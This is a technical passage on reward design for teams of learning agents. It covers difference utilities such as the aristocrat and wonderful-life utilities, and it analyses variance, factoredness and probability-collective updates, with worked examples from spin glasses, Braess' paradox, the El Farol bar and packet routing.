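The least likely move also changes as the agent learns, and Macready and Wolpert warn against updating the clamp too often. Agent 1's average utilities for moves 0 and 1 are 0 and 4 when its clamp is at 0, but −4 and 0 when the clamp is at 1. If it compares an old average for move 0 with a new one for move 1, it finds a difference of 0 if the clamp moved from 0 to 1, or 8 if the clamp moved from 1 to 0, instead of the correct 4. An agent that reuses data from earlier blocks has to recompute the old utilities whenever the clamp changes.

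With three or more moves, the best weights also depend on how the agent uses its estimates. The derivation assumes the plain gradient step. Macready and Wolpert also consider a rule, which they call nearest Newton, that multiplies each move's change by the move's current probability. For this rule, they replace 1/L(xᵢ) in the weights with

(qᵢ(xᵢ)²/L(xᵢ)) · {[1 − qᵢ(xᵢ)]² + Σ qᵢ(xᵢ′)²},

where the sum runs over the agent's other moves. Take an agent that plays three moves with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with counts in the same proportions. The plain gradient step calls for weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Nearest Newton calls for 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29, so the rarest move now has the smallest weight. This rule barely changes small probabilities, so errors about rare moves do less harm. Macready and Wolpert nevertheless report that AU and WLU in their original forms work well with other update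 rules, and far better than G. Policy-gradient methods have minimum-variance baselines of their own, which *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) and *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derive.

### An experiment with fifty spins

Lee and Wolpert (2004), in *Product distribution theory for control of multi-agent systems*, tested these predictions on a spin glass, a standard physics model of many two-way switches that pull on one another. They arranged 50 spins in a circle and treated each as an agent that chooses −1 or 1. (The paper gives the spins an angular momentum of 3/2, which would mean four states, but its algorithm lists only these two moves.) Each spin interacts with three neighbours on either side and with itself, and an external field pushes it one way or the other. The score is

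G = Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

with every field hᵢ and coupling Jᵢⱼ drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. Lower scores are better here.

Lee and Wolpert ran 40 simulations to compare three private utilities: the raw score, AU with uniform weights and AU with inverse-count weights. All the agents started with even odds, played blocks of 100 rounds and took one gradient step after each block, at a range of temperatures. After 20 blocks, Lee and Wolpert measured the quantity the agents were trying to minimise, which combines the expected score with the bonus for spread-out strategies.

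AU converged faster than the raw score, as the theory predicts. This is unsurprising given the size of the noise. In the 100 rounds of the first block, each agent plays each move about 50 times, and the true difference between its moves is 2hᵢ, typically about 0.6. For fields and couplings of typical size, the estimate of this difference from raw scores has a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is larger than the difference itself, while the estimate from AU has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

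The weighted AU beat the uniform AU only "barely", in Lee and Wolpert's word. The two are almost the same at first, because the agents play both moves about equally often. They differ more as the strategies become lopsided. When an agent plays one move 90 times out of 100, uniform weights give 2.8 times the variance of inverse-count weights. But both versions remove the noise from the 43 spins that agent i doesn't interact with, which accounts for most of the advantage over the raw score.

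At a temperature of 0.2, the weighted AU did not perform best. Lee and Wolpert suggest that the blocks were too short. At low temperatures the agents strongly favour one move and may never play the other in 100 rounds. The algorithm then adds a round in which the agent's move is changed to the missing one, giving that move a count of one instead of zero. This violates the derivation's assumption of independent sampling. As evidence, they show that counts of exactly one were more common at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.6.

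This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lee and Wolpert say that the uniform AU doesn't need the extra rounds. Its weights don't need them, but an agent that averages piles still needs at least one round in each pile. According to the variance formula, the weighted AU should have its largest advantage when one move is rare. With counts of 99 and 1, uniform weights give about 25 times the variance of inverse-count weights. The artificial rounds would have to harm learning enough to outweigh that advantage. They could do so by exposing the other 49 agents to a rare move more often than the agent's strategy would produce it, although this would affect the uniform AU as well.

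Lee and Wolpert's further evidence comes from WLU. At the same temperature, they compared clamping to the least likely move with clamping to the most likely one, in blocks of 100 and 200 rounds. They report that the larger blocks corrected the problem caused by the artificial rounds. This fits their explanation, but it tests a different utility. They did not rerun the weighted and uniform AU with larger blocks, which would have tested the explanation directly.

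### What the extra scores cost

AU can require the score for every move the agent could have made, while WLU requires it for one. A designer who has a formula for G can often avoid most of this work. The spin-glass score has 250 terms, but flipping one spin changes only seven of them, the one for its own field and the six for its couplings to neighbours. The rest cancel in the subtraction, so each agent can compute its difference utility from seven terms without computing G. Macready and Wolpert point out that, in general, such cancellation can make a difference utility easier to compute than the score itself.

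An agent that computes the score for all its moves can use those scores more efficiently than by forming AU and averaging piles. Macready and Wolpert note that the extra evaluations give the agent its utility for every possible move in that round. The agent can then average each move's score over all the rounds. With two moves this gains nothing, because the inverse-count AU already gives the same estimate. With ten moves, played equally often and with scores that vary independently, the resulting step has one ninth of the variance it has with the inverse-count AU. The inverse-count AU is therefore the best quantity to subtract from G when the agent sorts its rounds into piles, but it is not always the best use of the extra scores.

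AU takes more computation when the score comes from running a simulator and nothing cancels. In a team of n agents with two moves each, computing AU for every agent takes n extra runs per round. The same computing time would allow n + 1 times as many ordinary rounds, which would divide the variance of the raw estimate by n + 1. This brings the raw variance down from 23.55 to 4.7 in the four-agent example, and from 624 to 6.2 in the team of 100. AU's variance of 0.16 is still lower by factors of 29 and 39, respectively, but its advantage hardly grows with team size once we count the simulator runs.

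WLU needs an extra simulator run only when the agent plays something other than the clamped move. In the block of 25 rounds, clamping agent 1 to its rare move takes 20 extra runs and gives a variance of 0.20, while clamping to its common move takes five and gives 0.80. Each extra run gives one observation of δ, so the two clamps are equally accurate for the same number of extra runs. Clamping to the least likely move gives the most accurate estimate for a given number of rounds, but it doesn't reduce the simulator time needed to reach a given accuracy.

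### Scores that also depend on chance

So far the score has depended only on the agents' moves. Many simulators also add randomness, and the subtraction then works well only if both scores use the same random draws. Moghaddasi (2026) measured how much this matters in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. The benchmark simulates a fire that spreads at random across a grid while eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) try to contain it. To compute an agent's difference utility, the simulator replays one step from a saved state without that agent's firefighting, using the same random numbers for the fire.

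Moghaddasi took 256 single-agent cases from 32 saved moments and ran the two versions of the step with both shared and independent random numbers. The average difference is the same, but its variance was 934 times larger with independent numbers. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two terms' variances minus twice the covariance between the terms, and independent random numbers remove the covariance. In 46.9% of the samples with independent numbers, the agent's firefighting appeared to make the fire worse, which is impossible under the simulation's rules and never happened with shared numbers.

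Moghaddasi compared three clamps: deleting only the agent's firefighting, replacing its action with the same movement and no firefighting, and replacing its action with standing still. All three gave the same immediate credit in all 256 cases, because the burning in that step depended on what the agent did to the ground and not on where it stood. The agent's position could still matter in later steps, which this test didn't measure.

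Agents trained on the replayed difference did better than agents trained on the shared reward in all eight pairs of training runs. The benchmark's burn score, which measures how long cells burn on average, was 20.9% instead of 26.6%. The replays are possible because the simulator can return to any saved moment, whereas real fire crews cannot repeat an afternoon with one crew missing.

### When the subtracted score is a prediction

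If the designer has no formula or replayable simulator, they can train a model to predict the score for moves the agent didn't make. This weakens the argument for clamping to the rarest move, because the model has seen the fewest examples of that move. Moghaddasi makes the same point about learned predictions that average over all of an agent's actions.

The formula for the variance added by a poor subtraction shows how accurate the predictions must be. For agent 1, the inverse counts add up to 0.25. Suppose it clamps to move 1, but its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are unrelated to the others' moves, they add 0.25 · 4 = 1 to the variance, which rises from 0.20 to 1.20. Clamping to the common move with accurate predictions would then be better, with a variance of 0.80. Both variances are still far below the raw score's 23.55.

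*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) follows this reasoning and does the opposite of what Macready and Wolpert recommend. The agents are cars that choose a steering angle from a continuous range, so most possible angles have never come up in training. Huang's method draws each car's clamped action at random from that car's past actions. Frequent actions are therefore the most likely to be drawn, and the model has had the most training in predicting their results.

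Huang also reports that one randomly drawn action worked better than an average over several. This doesn't follow from the variance argument, since averaging over several draws should reduce the noise from the random choice of clamp. The result may depend on how the predictive model learns. The derivation of AU leaves this out because it assumes that the agent can obtain the exact score for any move.

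## How the collective-intelligence framework judges a private utility

In 1999, early in their programme at NASA Ames, Wolpert and Tumer first judged a private utility by two tests rather than by bias and variance. The utility should rise exactly when the team's score, or world utility, rises, and an agent should be able to detect its own effect on its private utility. They called a team designed this way a COIN, short for "collective intelligence". Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, give the human economy as a natural example, with people as the agents and gross domestic product as one possible world utility.

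*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that a detailed model of many interacting learners is hard to build, and that a design based on a slightly wrong model may fail. Wolpert and Tumer therefore wanted to choose private utilities without first modelling the team. They assumed instead that each agent is fairly good at increasing whatever number it receives, which leaves the designer to choose how that number is calculated.

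Their main candidate was the WLU, which originally clamped the agent's move to zero, as if the agent had never existed. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which the other townspeople lead different lives without the hero. The WLU instead keeps everyone else's moves as they were. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, a paper first published in 2002, count this as a strength because a designer needs to know only what happened and the formula for G, and doesn't have to predict how the others would have reacted.

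### Why it is not enough for private utilities to add up to the score

If each agent's private utility is its own share of the score, and the shares add up to G, an agent can still lower G by increasing its share while reducing the others' shares by more. G must rise if every agent's share rises, but agents don't choose their moves together, so this isn't guaranteed.

The 2002 paper illustrates this with six drivers travelling between two towns by two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a long road. When x drivers use a road, the cost to each is 10x if the road is narrow and 50 + x if it is long. If the drivers split evenly, each has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83, for a total of 498. Someone then builds a short cut, with a cost of 10 + x per driver, that lets a driver take both narrow roads and avoid both long ones. The drivers settle with two on each of the three paths. Each driver's cost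 is now 92 and the total is 552, so the new road has made everyone worse off, an effect known as Braess' paradox.

No driver gains by leaving the short cut, because returning to one of the old routes would raise its cost to 93. But if one driver did return, a narrow road would carry one fewer car and the group's total cost would fall from 552 to 524. A driver who minimises its own cost therefore makes the wrong choice for the group, even though the group's cost is the sum of the six drivers' costs.

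A private utility is factored if, whenever an agent changes its own move and the others keep theirs, the utility rises exactly when G rises. G is factored, but a driver's own cost is not. Every difference utility is also factored, because the subtracted term stays the same when only the agent's own move changes. If the six drivers had factored utilities and moved one at a time, they would abandon the short cut until the total was back to 498.

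When no agent in a factored team can improve its private utility by changing its own move, no agent can improve G that way either. Wolpert and Tumer call such a point a local maximum of G. Better outcomes may still exist, but reaching them would require two or more agents to change their moves together.

### Intelligence and the central equation

To compare private utilities measured on different scales, Wolpert and Tumer convert them into percentiles. An agent's percentile, which they call its intelligence, is the fraction of its possible moves that would have done no better than the one it made, given what the other agents did. If an agent has ten moves and six of them, including the one it made, do no better, its intelligence is 0.6. The best move has an intelligence of 1, even if the agent picked it by luck.

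Let ε_g be the list of the agents' intelligences according to their private utilities, and ε_G the list according to G. Let s stand for everything the designer can choose, including the private utilities. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer build their analysis on what they call the central equation:

P(G | s) = Σ P(G | ε_G, s) · P(ε_G | ε_g, s) · P(ε_g | s).

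The sum runs over all possible values of the two lists (the original uses integrals). The equation is true of any design, because it only splits the probability of a score into cases. Its use is to separate three ways in which a team can fail:

- P(ε_g | s) describes how well the agents do by their own private utilities. It suffers when they can't tell which of their moves are good.
- P(ε_G | ε_g, s) describes whether moves that are good for the private utilities are also good for G. If every private utility is factored, the two lists are identical.
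- P(G | ε_G, s) describes how high the score is when each agent has done well given the others' moves. A team can be stuck at a poor local maximum, where every agent has an intelligence of 1.

The choice of private utilities mainly addresses the first two problems. For poor local maxima, a designer can add a search method such as simulated annealing, which accepts some bad moves early on to explore. Tumer and Wolpert report in *A Survey of Collectives* that a hybrid of the two approaches outperformed simulated annealing alone by more than two orders of magnitude.

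### Learnability and the original aristocrat utility

Learnability measures how easily an agent can see its own effect on its private utility. It is the average change in that utility when the agent redraws its own move, divided by the average change when the other agents redraw theirs.

Suppose that in the four-agent team, agents 1 and 3 have just played 1 and agents 2 and 4 have played 0, for a score of 12. If agent 1 redraws its move by tossing a coin, the score changes by 1 point on average, compared with 9.5 points if the other three redraw theirs. The learnability of G for agent 1 is the ratio of these changes, about 0.11. Subtracting the score with x₁ = 0 leaves the effect of agent 1's redraw at 1 point but reduces the effect of the others' redraws to 2, so learnability rises to 0.5.

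In their 2001 paper, Wolpert and Tumer average the inverse ratio over situations and call the result opacity. They prove that high opacity limits how intelligent an agent's moves can be on average. Low opacity doesn't guarantee good moves, but they say the limit is usually tight in practice.

A utility that depends only on the agent's own move has perfect learnability, but in general it can't also be factored. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of two agents who each choose a number, with G equal to the product. Whether an agent should raise its number depends on the sign of the other's, and a utility that doesn't depend on the other agent's number can't reflect this. The flat payment considered earlier, which rewarded agent 1 for playing 1 regardless of agent 2's move, isn't factored for the same reason.

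Wolpert and Tumer therefore recommend compromising between the two tests, with more weight on factoredness as the team approaches equilibrium, so that it doesn't settle in the wrong place. The compromise helped in 50-agent simulations by Wolpert and Lawson (2001), described in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, where some non-factored utilities with low opacity consistently did better than their factored counterparts. This resembles accepting a small bias in exchange for much less variance.

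Every difference utility is factored, so a designer can look for the one with the lowest opacity. Wolpert and Tumer found that, under what they call benign approximations, the best term to subtract is E[G | x₋ᵢ]. This is the expected score given the others' actual moves, averaged over the agent's own move according to its current probabilities. Subtracting it from G gives the original AU.

The inverse-count AU gave the least noisy gradient estimate, but it does not have the lowest opacity. Opacity concerns the noise in a typical round, so the moves an agent makes most often matter most. If we measure the variance of the utility after each move and weight it by how often agent 1 makes that move in the block of 25 rounds, we get 0.64 for the AU weighted by agent 1's own probabilities and 2.08 for the inverse-count AU.

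The original AU is also circular. Its definition uses the agent's probabilities, which change once the agent starts learning from it. The utility is then no longer the AU for the agent's new behaviour.

Suppose agent 1 plays 1 with probability 0.2. Its AU averages 3.2 after move 1 and −0.8 after move 0. The agent learns that move 1 is better and raises the probability to 0.9. Its AU now averages 0.4 after move 1 and −3.6 after move 0. The difference is 4 in both cases, so either version works on its own. But comparing an old average with a new one gives a difference of 1.2 or 6.8, which is the same kind of error that changing the clamp causes. If the designer freezes the old weights, the utility remains unbiased but no longer has the lowest opacity.

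Wolpert and Tumer say that there are ways around this problem, but that it is often easier to use the WLU, whose definition doesn't involve the agent's probabilities. They also suggest clamping the agent to its average move. If an agent has three equally likely moves, for example, the clamp is one third of each. The agent could never make this move, but the formula for G may still give it a score. The resulting WLU equals the AU if the score of the average move equals the average of the scores, and approximates the AU if G is fairly smooth. It is still a difference utility because the clamp is fixed, even if the agent could never play it.

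### A factored utility that teaches the wrong move

Factored utilities are a larger class than difference utilities. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proves which utilities belong to it, while the 2002 routing paper proves only that a version of the WLU does. For agents that each act once, the general result is that gᵢ is factored if and only if

gᵢ(x) = Φᵢ(x₋ᵢ, G(x)),

where Φᵢ increases with G for every x₋ᵢ.

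If gᵢ is factored and the other agents' moves are fixed, any two of agent i's moves that give the same G must also give the same gᵢ. Otherwise, switching to the move with the higher gᵢ would raise gᵢ without raising G. So gᵢ depends only on G and increases with it. Conversely, any utility of this form is factored.

A difference utility is the case Φᵢ = G − D(x₋ᵢ). Φᵢ can also scale G by a factor that depends on the other agents' moves, which can cause problems when those moves vary.

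Suppose agent 2 tosses a fair coin, and a designer rewards agent 1 with the percentage by which its move changed the score relative to playing 0.

| Agent 2's move | G if x₁ = 0 | G if x₁ = 1 | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21 | +1 | +5 |
| 1 | 100 | 98 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 60 | 59.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

In each of the first two rows, the percentage has the same sign as the change in points, so the reward is factored. But the reward multiplies the gain in the first row by five and leaves the loss in the second unchanged. Agent 1 therefore receives an average reward of +1.5 for playing 1 and learns to do so, more firmly with more data, even though this lowers the team's score by an average of half a point per round.

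The intelligence measure doesn't reveal the problem either. Each move is better half of the time, when its intelligence is 1, and worse the other half, when its intelligence is 1/2. Both moves therefore have an average intelligence of 0.75 according to G, although one scores half a point less on average. Percentiles ignore the sizes of gains and losses, which determine the better move on average. In the central equation, the lost half point appears only in P(G | ε_G, s), the factor that the choice of private utility was not supposed to affect much.

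This does more harm if the other agents keep varying their moves. If agent 2 learns from G, it will soon settle on move 1, which is worth about 80 points more. Agent 1 then sees only the second row and learns to play 0, the correct move. If agent 2's coin stands for something that never settles, such as the weather, agent 1 will keep playing the wrong move. Multiplying G by the same positive constant in every situation does much less harm. It biases the size of the gradient but not its direction, which has the same effect as changing the step size.

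Game theory makes the same distinction. Difference utilities, as noted earlier, are those for which G is an exact potential. In their 1996 paper on potential games, Monderer and Shapley also introduced ordinal potentials, which only have to change in the same direction as the player's payoff, not by the same amount. The factored utilities are those for which G is an ordinal potential. (Wolpert and Tumer use "exact potential game" more narrowly, for a team in which every agent receives G itself.)

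An ordinal potential is enough to guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium if they take turns and each makes a move that improves its payoff against the others' current moves. G then rises with every step, and because it has finitely many values, the process must stop, which happens only at an equilibrium. This is how the six drivers would get back to a total of 498. Agents that all draw from mixed strategies at once and learn from averages need the sizes of the changes as well as their signs.

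### Tolls and auctions

Economists would deal with the short cut by charging drivers for the delay they cause others, which is called an externality. The WLU produces the same charge. When there are two drivers on each path, removing one from the short cut would cut the total cost from 552 to 399. That driver's WLU, counted as a cost, is therefore 153, made up of its own cost of 92 and 61 in extra costs to others. If the driver switched to one of the old routes, its own cost would be 93 and the extra costs to others would be 32, for a WLU of 125. With the charges included, the driver saves 28 by switching, which is exactly how much the total cost falls.

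In their survey, Tumer and Wolpert describe the WLU that clamps an agent to absence as closely related to making agents bear their externalities, as in the Groves mechanism from economics. The closest match is Clarke's mechanism, a special case of the Groves mechanism. In this mechanism, participants report how much each outcome is worth to them, a rule picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others.

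For example, suppose three people bid for one item, which they value at 10, 7 and 3. The highest bidder wins and pays 7, the value the second bidder would have received, and so gains 3. If we treat the bids as moves and clamp the winner to not bidding, the WLU is also 3, because the item would then go to the second bidder and the total value would be 7 instead of 10. But if we hold the allocation fixed, nobody uses the item once the winner is gone, and the WLU is 10. The two approaches therefore agree only when the comparison recomputes the allocation. The traffic example has no allocation rule, and the other drivers stay on their roads.

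Clarke's mechanism also has a different purpose, which is to give people no reason to misreport what an outcome is worth to them. Its payments do this by making each participant's payoff the total value plus a term that the participant's own report can't change. Wolpert and Tumer's agents are programs with no valuations to hide, so the designer can choose the subtracted term purely to reduce noise. Clamping an agent to absence is often not the best choice for reducing noise, a prediction that Wolpert and Tumer tested in a game about a bar.

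### Choosing a night at the bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur devised the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave 168 agents a choice of seven nights each week. A night with x guests adds x · exp(−x/6) to the weekly score, and this amount is highest at six guests. There are four times as many agents as needed to give every night six guests. If they spread out evenly, with 24 each night, the weekly score is about 3.1. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, for a score of about 13.2.

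Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night and chose a night at random, favouring those with higher estimates. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards: the score itself, an equal share of the score for the agent's own night, and the WLU with the agent clamped to staying at home. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Reward | Score in a typical run after 2,000 weeks |
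|---|---|
| WLU | 13.05 |
| G | 6.01 |
| Equal share | 3.25 |

Teams that learned from G eventually reached the optimum, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as teams that learned from the WLU. In a variant where only one night counted towards the score, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the WLU teams. Since both rewards are close to factored in this game, the difference in speed reflects noise. Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the WLU at about 11 times that of G.

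The equal shares add up to G, but teams that learned from them did worse over time because the shares reward agents for leaving the best arrangement. In that arrangement, an agent on the overcrowded night gets a share of almost nothing. By moving to one of the good nights, it would get a share of 0.31 but lower the score by about 0.03. It would therefore move if rewarded with its equal share, but not if rewarded with the WLU.

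In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer used the bar problem again to compare clamps. They created six versions of the game, with agents attending from one night a week in the first to six in the last, and clamped the agents in three ways: to staying at home, to attending every night, and to the average move. When agents attend one night, the average move is one seventh of an appearance on each night. Clamping to the average move approximates the AU for an agent that chooses all its moves equally often. Wolpert and Tumer knew that agents would stop doing this once they learned, but assuming it let them avoid the circularity in the AU.

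When agents attended one night, teams using the average clamp quickly reached the optimum, while teams using the stay-at-home clamp reached a good but lower score. The average clamp also did better in the other versions. The every-night clamp did poorly when agents attended few nights but caught up when they attended six, in which case it is almost identical to the average clamp.

With the stay-at-home clamp, an agent's reward is approximately the value of one more guest on the night it chose. The average clamp also subtracts roughly the value of one more guest averaged over all seven nights. That average doesn't affect which night the agent should choose, but it varies with the other agents' moves, so subtracting it reduces the noise.

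Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents. G worked adequately in small teams but got worse as the team grew. The WLUs were much less sensitive to team size, though how well they scaled depended noticeably on the clamp. The comparison across the six versions was fair to G in that Wolpert and Tumer ran each reward at its best temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the agents choose. The average clamp was also the least sensitive to temperature, so its advantage would probably be larger for a designer who can't tune the temperature carefully.

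### Routing packets

The routing experiments test the WLU on a more practical task. In a data network, each router usually sends packets along the path that minimizes their own delay, ignoring the delay this causes other traffic. In the 1999 study, Wolpert and colleagues compared this approach with the WLU on two small networks. For each destination, routers received the total delay minus the delay that would remain if all traffic to that destination were removed. The utilities were only approximately factored, because the clamp ignored some effects on other traffic.

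The study included routers that knew the recent load on every router, and routers that predicted the WLU from their own past observations. The table shows the average total delay over 50 runs.

| Network and load | Shortest path, full knowledge | WLU, full knowledge | WLU, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
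| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

With full knowledge, shortest-path routing was on average 12.5% worse than WLU routing. The learning routers closed 36% of this gap overall, and between 20% and 46% in each of the six cases. Wolpert and colleagues call the full-knowledge WLU result the theoretical optimum, but the 2002 paper shows that WLU routing can be suboptimal because it ignores how current traffic affects later delays. The gap between shortest-path routing and the true optimum may therefore be larger.

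The learning routers, which beat full-knowledge routing, also had more help than the description suggests. At each decision, they chose at random between the path they had learned and the path a full-knowledge shortest-path router would take.

For the 2002 paper, Wolpert and Tumer tested networks of five to eighteen routers, including the road network from the six-driver example. They ran each network with and without extra links to see whether Braess' paradox would appear. Across the 26 combinations of network, cost formula and load in their tables, the extra links raised the average cost in 18 with shortest-path routing, but in only five with the WLU. On the road network with a load of four, for example, the short cut raised the cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 with shortest-path routing, and from 72.3 to 73.4 with the WLU. Wolpert and Tumer say that shortest-path costs were up to 32%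 higher than WLU costs, although one row of their results shows a 41% difference.

The routers here also relied partly on full knowledge. A "steering" parameter, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, controlled how often a router's decision came from the full-knowledge WLU algorithm instead of its own learning. Without steering, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing on the road network and worse on the largest network, but a small amount of steering was enough for them to outperform it. Neither routing study included routers that learned from the total delay. The routing results therefore support replacing each router's selfish goal with one that accounts for other traffic, but only the bar experiments show that the WLU is also easier to learn from than G.

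## Estimating and updating from blocks of samples

The theory behind the bar and routing experiments, which compared private utilities, never defined what the agents' strategies as a whole were supposed to maximise. Macready and Wolpert describe this as the main gap in the collective-intelligence work. Wolpert filled it from 2003 onwards with a framework called probability collectives, which optimises the agents' probabilities instead of their moves. Because the probability of choosing a move such as "Tuesday" can change by a small amount, gradient methods work even when the moves are unordered categories.

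### Trading the expected score against entropy

The team's strategies should maximise

F(q) = E[G] + T · S(q), with S(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x).

Here q is the product distribution formed by all the agents' strategies, and S(q) is its entropy. Because the agents draw their moves independently, S(q) is the sum of their separate entropies. It is highest when every agent plays all its moves equally often, and zero when each agent always plays a single move. The temperature T is how many points of expected score one unit of entropy is worth. The objective in the original papers is a cost to be minimised, so it has the opposite signs and is called the maxent Lagrangian.

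Wolpert and colleagues justify the entropy term by starting from a target γ for the expected score. Many strategies reach a given target, and choosing the one with the highest entropy adds the fewest assumptions beyond it. This strategy maximises S(q) + β(E[G] − γ), where β is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that enforces the target. Dividing by β and dropping the constant γ leaves F(q) with T = 1/β. A higher target corresponds to a lower temperature T, so the designer can lower T step by step without choosing a target.

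Statistical physics leads to the same formula. The Boltzmann distribution gives each joint move a probability p(x) = exp(G(x)/T)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At low temperatures it puts almost all its weight on the best joint moves, but it is rarely a product distribution. The Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) = ln Z − F(q)/T.

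Since Z does not depend on q, maximising F finds the product distribution closest to p by this measure. Physicists call this distribution a mean-field approximation. *Free-Energy Machine for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) optimises the same quantity, using many copies of the product distribution at once and computing the gradients exactly.

If only one agent's strategy can change, F has a single peak, because the expected score is linear in that agent's probabilities and the entropy is concave. When all the strategies can change, F can have several peaks, and the agents may end up on a poor one.

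### The procedure

With sampling, the full method runs as follows.

1. Give every agent equal probabilities for all its moves, and set a high temperature.
2. Hold all the strategies fixed and play a block of L rounds, with every agent drawing its moves independently.
3. For each agent, compute its difference utility in every round, sort the rounds by the agent's own move and average each pile.
4. Update every agent's strategy from its averages and its current probabilities.
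5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strategies settle.
6. Lower the temperature and return to step 2, starting from the current strategies.
7. Stop when the strategies are concentrated enough, and take the most likely joint move or the best of several draws.

Constrained problems need another loop between steps 5 and 6. Macready and Wolpert add each constraint to the score with its own multiplier and adjust that multiplier in proportion to the average violation, so the penalty keeps growing while the agents keep breaking the constraint.

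Simulated annealing also lowers a temperature gradually, but it randomly changes a single candidate solution, whereas probability collectives directly updates a probability distribution over solutions.

### The gradient, term by term

The rate at which F changes with the probability qᵢ(xᵢ) is, apart from a constant that is the same for all of agent i's moves,

uᵢ(xᵢ) = E[G | xᵢ] − T ln qᵢ(xᵢ).

The agent has to estimate only the first term. The second term comes from the entropy and is the bonus for spread-out strategies mentioned earlier. It grows without limit as a move's probability falls toward zero, so the best strategies at any positive temperature give every move some chance.

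In the four-agent team, when the other three agents toss fair coins, agent 1 scores an average of 15 for move 0 and 19 for move 1. Suppose it plays move 1 with probability 0.2 and the temperature T is 4. The entropy terms are then 0.9 and 6.4, so the entries are 15.9 and 25.4. Move 1 has the higher entry more because the agent rarely plays it than because it scores better. The two entries are equal, and the gradient step is zero, when the agent plays move 1 with probability 0.73. If T drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98.

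In Macready and Wolpert's experiments, the agents calculate E[G | xᵢ] from a formula. There is no noise to reduce, so the agents don't use difference utilities.

One can also sample both terms together. If a strategy matched the Boltzmann distribution exactly, G(x) − T ln q(x) would be the same for every joint move, and an estimate built from its deviations would have no variance. *A Generative Neural Annealer for Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) relies on this property. It uses a neural network instead of a product distribution and also subtracts a baseline. Independent agents can rarely match the Boltzmann distribution, so some noise from the other agents' moves would remain.

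### Three ways to update, and what each does to the guarantee

**Gradient steps.** The agent adds α[uᵢ(xᵢ) − ū] to each probability, where ū is the unweighted mean of the entries of uᵢ and α is a small step size. The step is linear in the pile averages, so it is unbiased if the averages are. With α = 0.01, agent 1's probability of playing move 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

The guarantee assumes that α is fixed in advance. When a probability is near zero, a noisy step can make it negative, and Lee and Wolpert then halve the step. Suppose a move has probability 0.05 and its estimated change is +0.10 or −0.06, equally often. The average change is +0.02. A change of −0.06 would make the probability negative, so the program halves it to −0.03, which raises the average to +0.035. Macready and Wolpert warn that their analysis does not apply when the step size shrinks in some situations and not in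 others.

**Nearest Newton.** Newton's method uses the curvature of the objective to choose the length of each step. For a large team this normally means inverting a huge matrix, because the agents' probabilities interact. Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by temporarily allowing any joint distribution, not only products. The matrix is then diagonal and easy to invert. They take the Newton step and return to the nearest product distribution, which turns out to be the product of each agent's own marginal probabilities. The change in qᵢ(xᵢ) is

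(α/T) · qᵢ(xᵢ) · [uᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ qᵢ(xᵢ′)uᵢ(xᵢ′)].

Apart from the factor qᵢ(xᵢ), this update differs from the gradient step mainly by subtracting a weighted mean instead of a plain one. A full step (α = 1) moves agent 1 from 0.20 to 0.58.

The weighted mean contains the agent's mean utility. Macready and Wolpert show that the step is unbiased if the agent computes this mean by weighting each pile average by the true probability of its move, qᵢ(xᵢ). A simple average over all the rounds in the block instead weights each pile by how often its move occurred in that block.

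Suppose agent 1 has played move 1 in 8 rounds out of 25, or 32% of the time instead of 20%. Even with perfect pile averages, the shortcut gives a mean of 16.28 instead of 15.8. The changes then no longer add up to zero, so the new probabilities add up to 0.88 instead of 1. Rescaling them gives move 1 a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.58. Macready and Wolpert count this as bias because they treat the agent's list of moves as fixed. Over many blocks, the frequencies average out to the probabilities, so the shortcut mostly adds noise. The agent can easily avoid this noise because it knows its own probabilities.

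**Brouwer updating** uses the exponential update mentioned earlier, with probabilities proportional to exp(E[G | xᵢ]/T), to move an agent directly to its best strategy if the others stay fixed. Agent 1 goes from 0.20 to 0.73 in one step. The method is named after Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that the update leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged.

The exponential turns unbiased averages into biased probabilities. In the earlier example, the bias was small at a temperature of 4, but it grows as the temperature falls. At T = 1, agent 1 should play move 1 with probability 0.982. For simplicity, suppose its estimate of the 4-point advantage is equally likely to be one standard deviation too high or one standard deviation too low.

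| What agent 1 learns from | Estimated advantage | New probability of move 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | −0.85 or 8.85 | 0.299 or 1.000 | 0.650 |
| AU, inverse-count weights | 3.60 or 4.40 | 0.973 or 0.988 | 0.981 |

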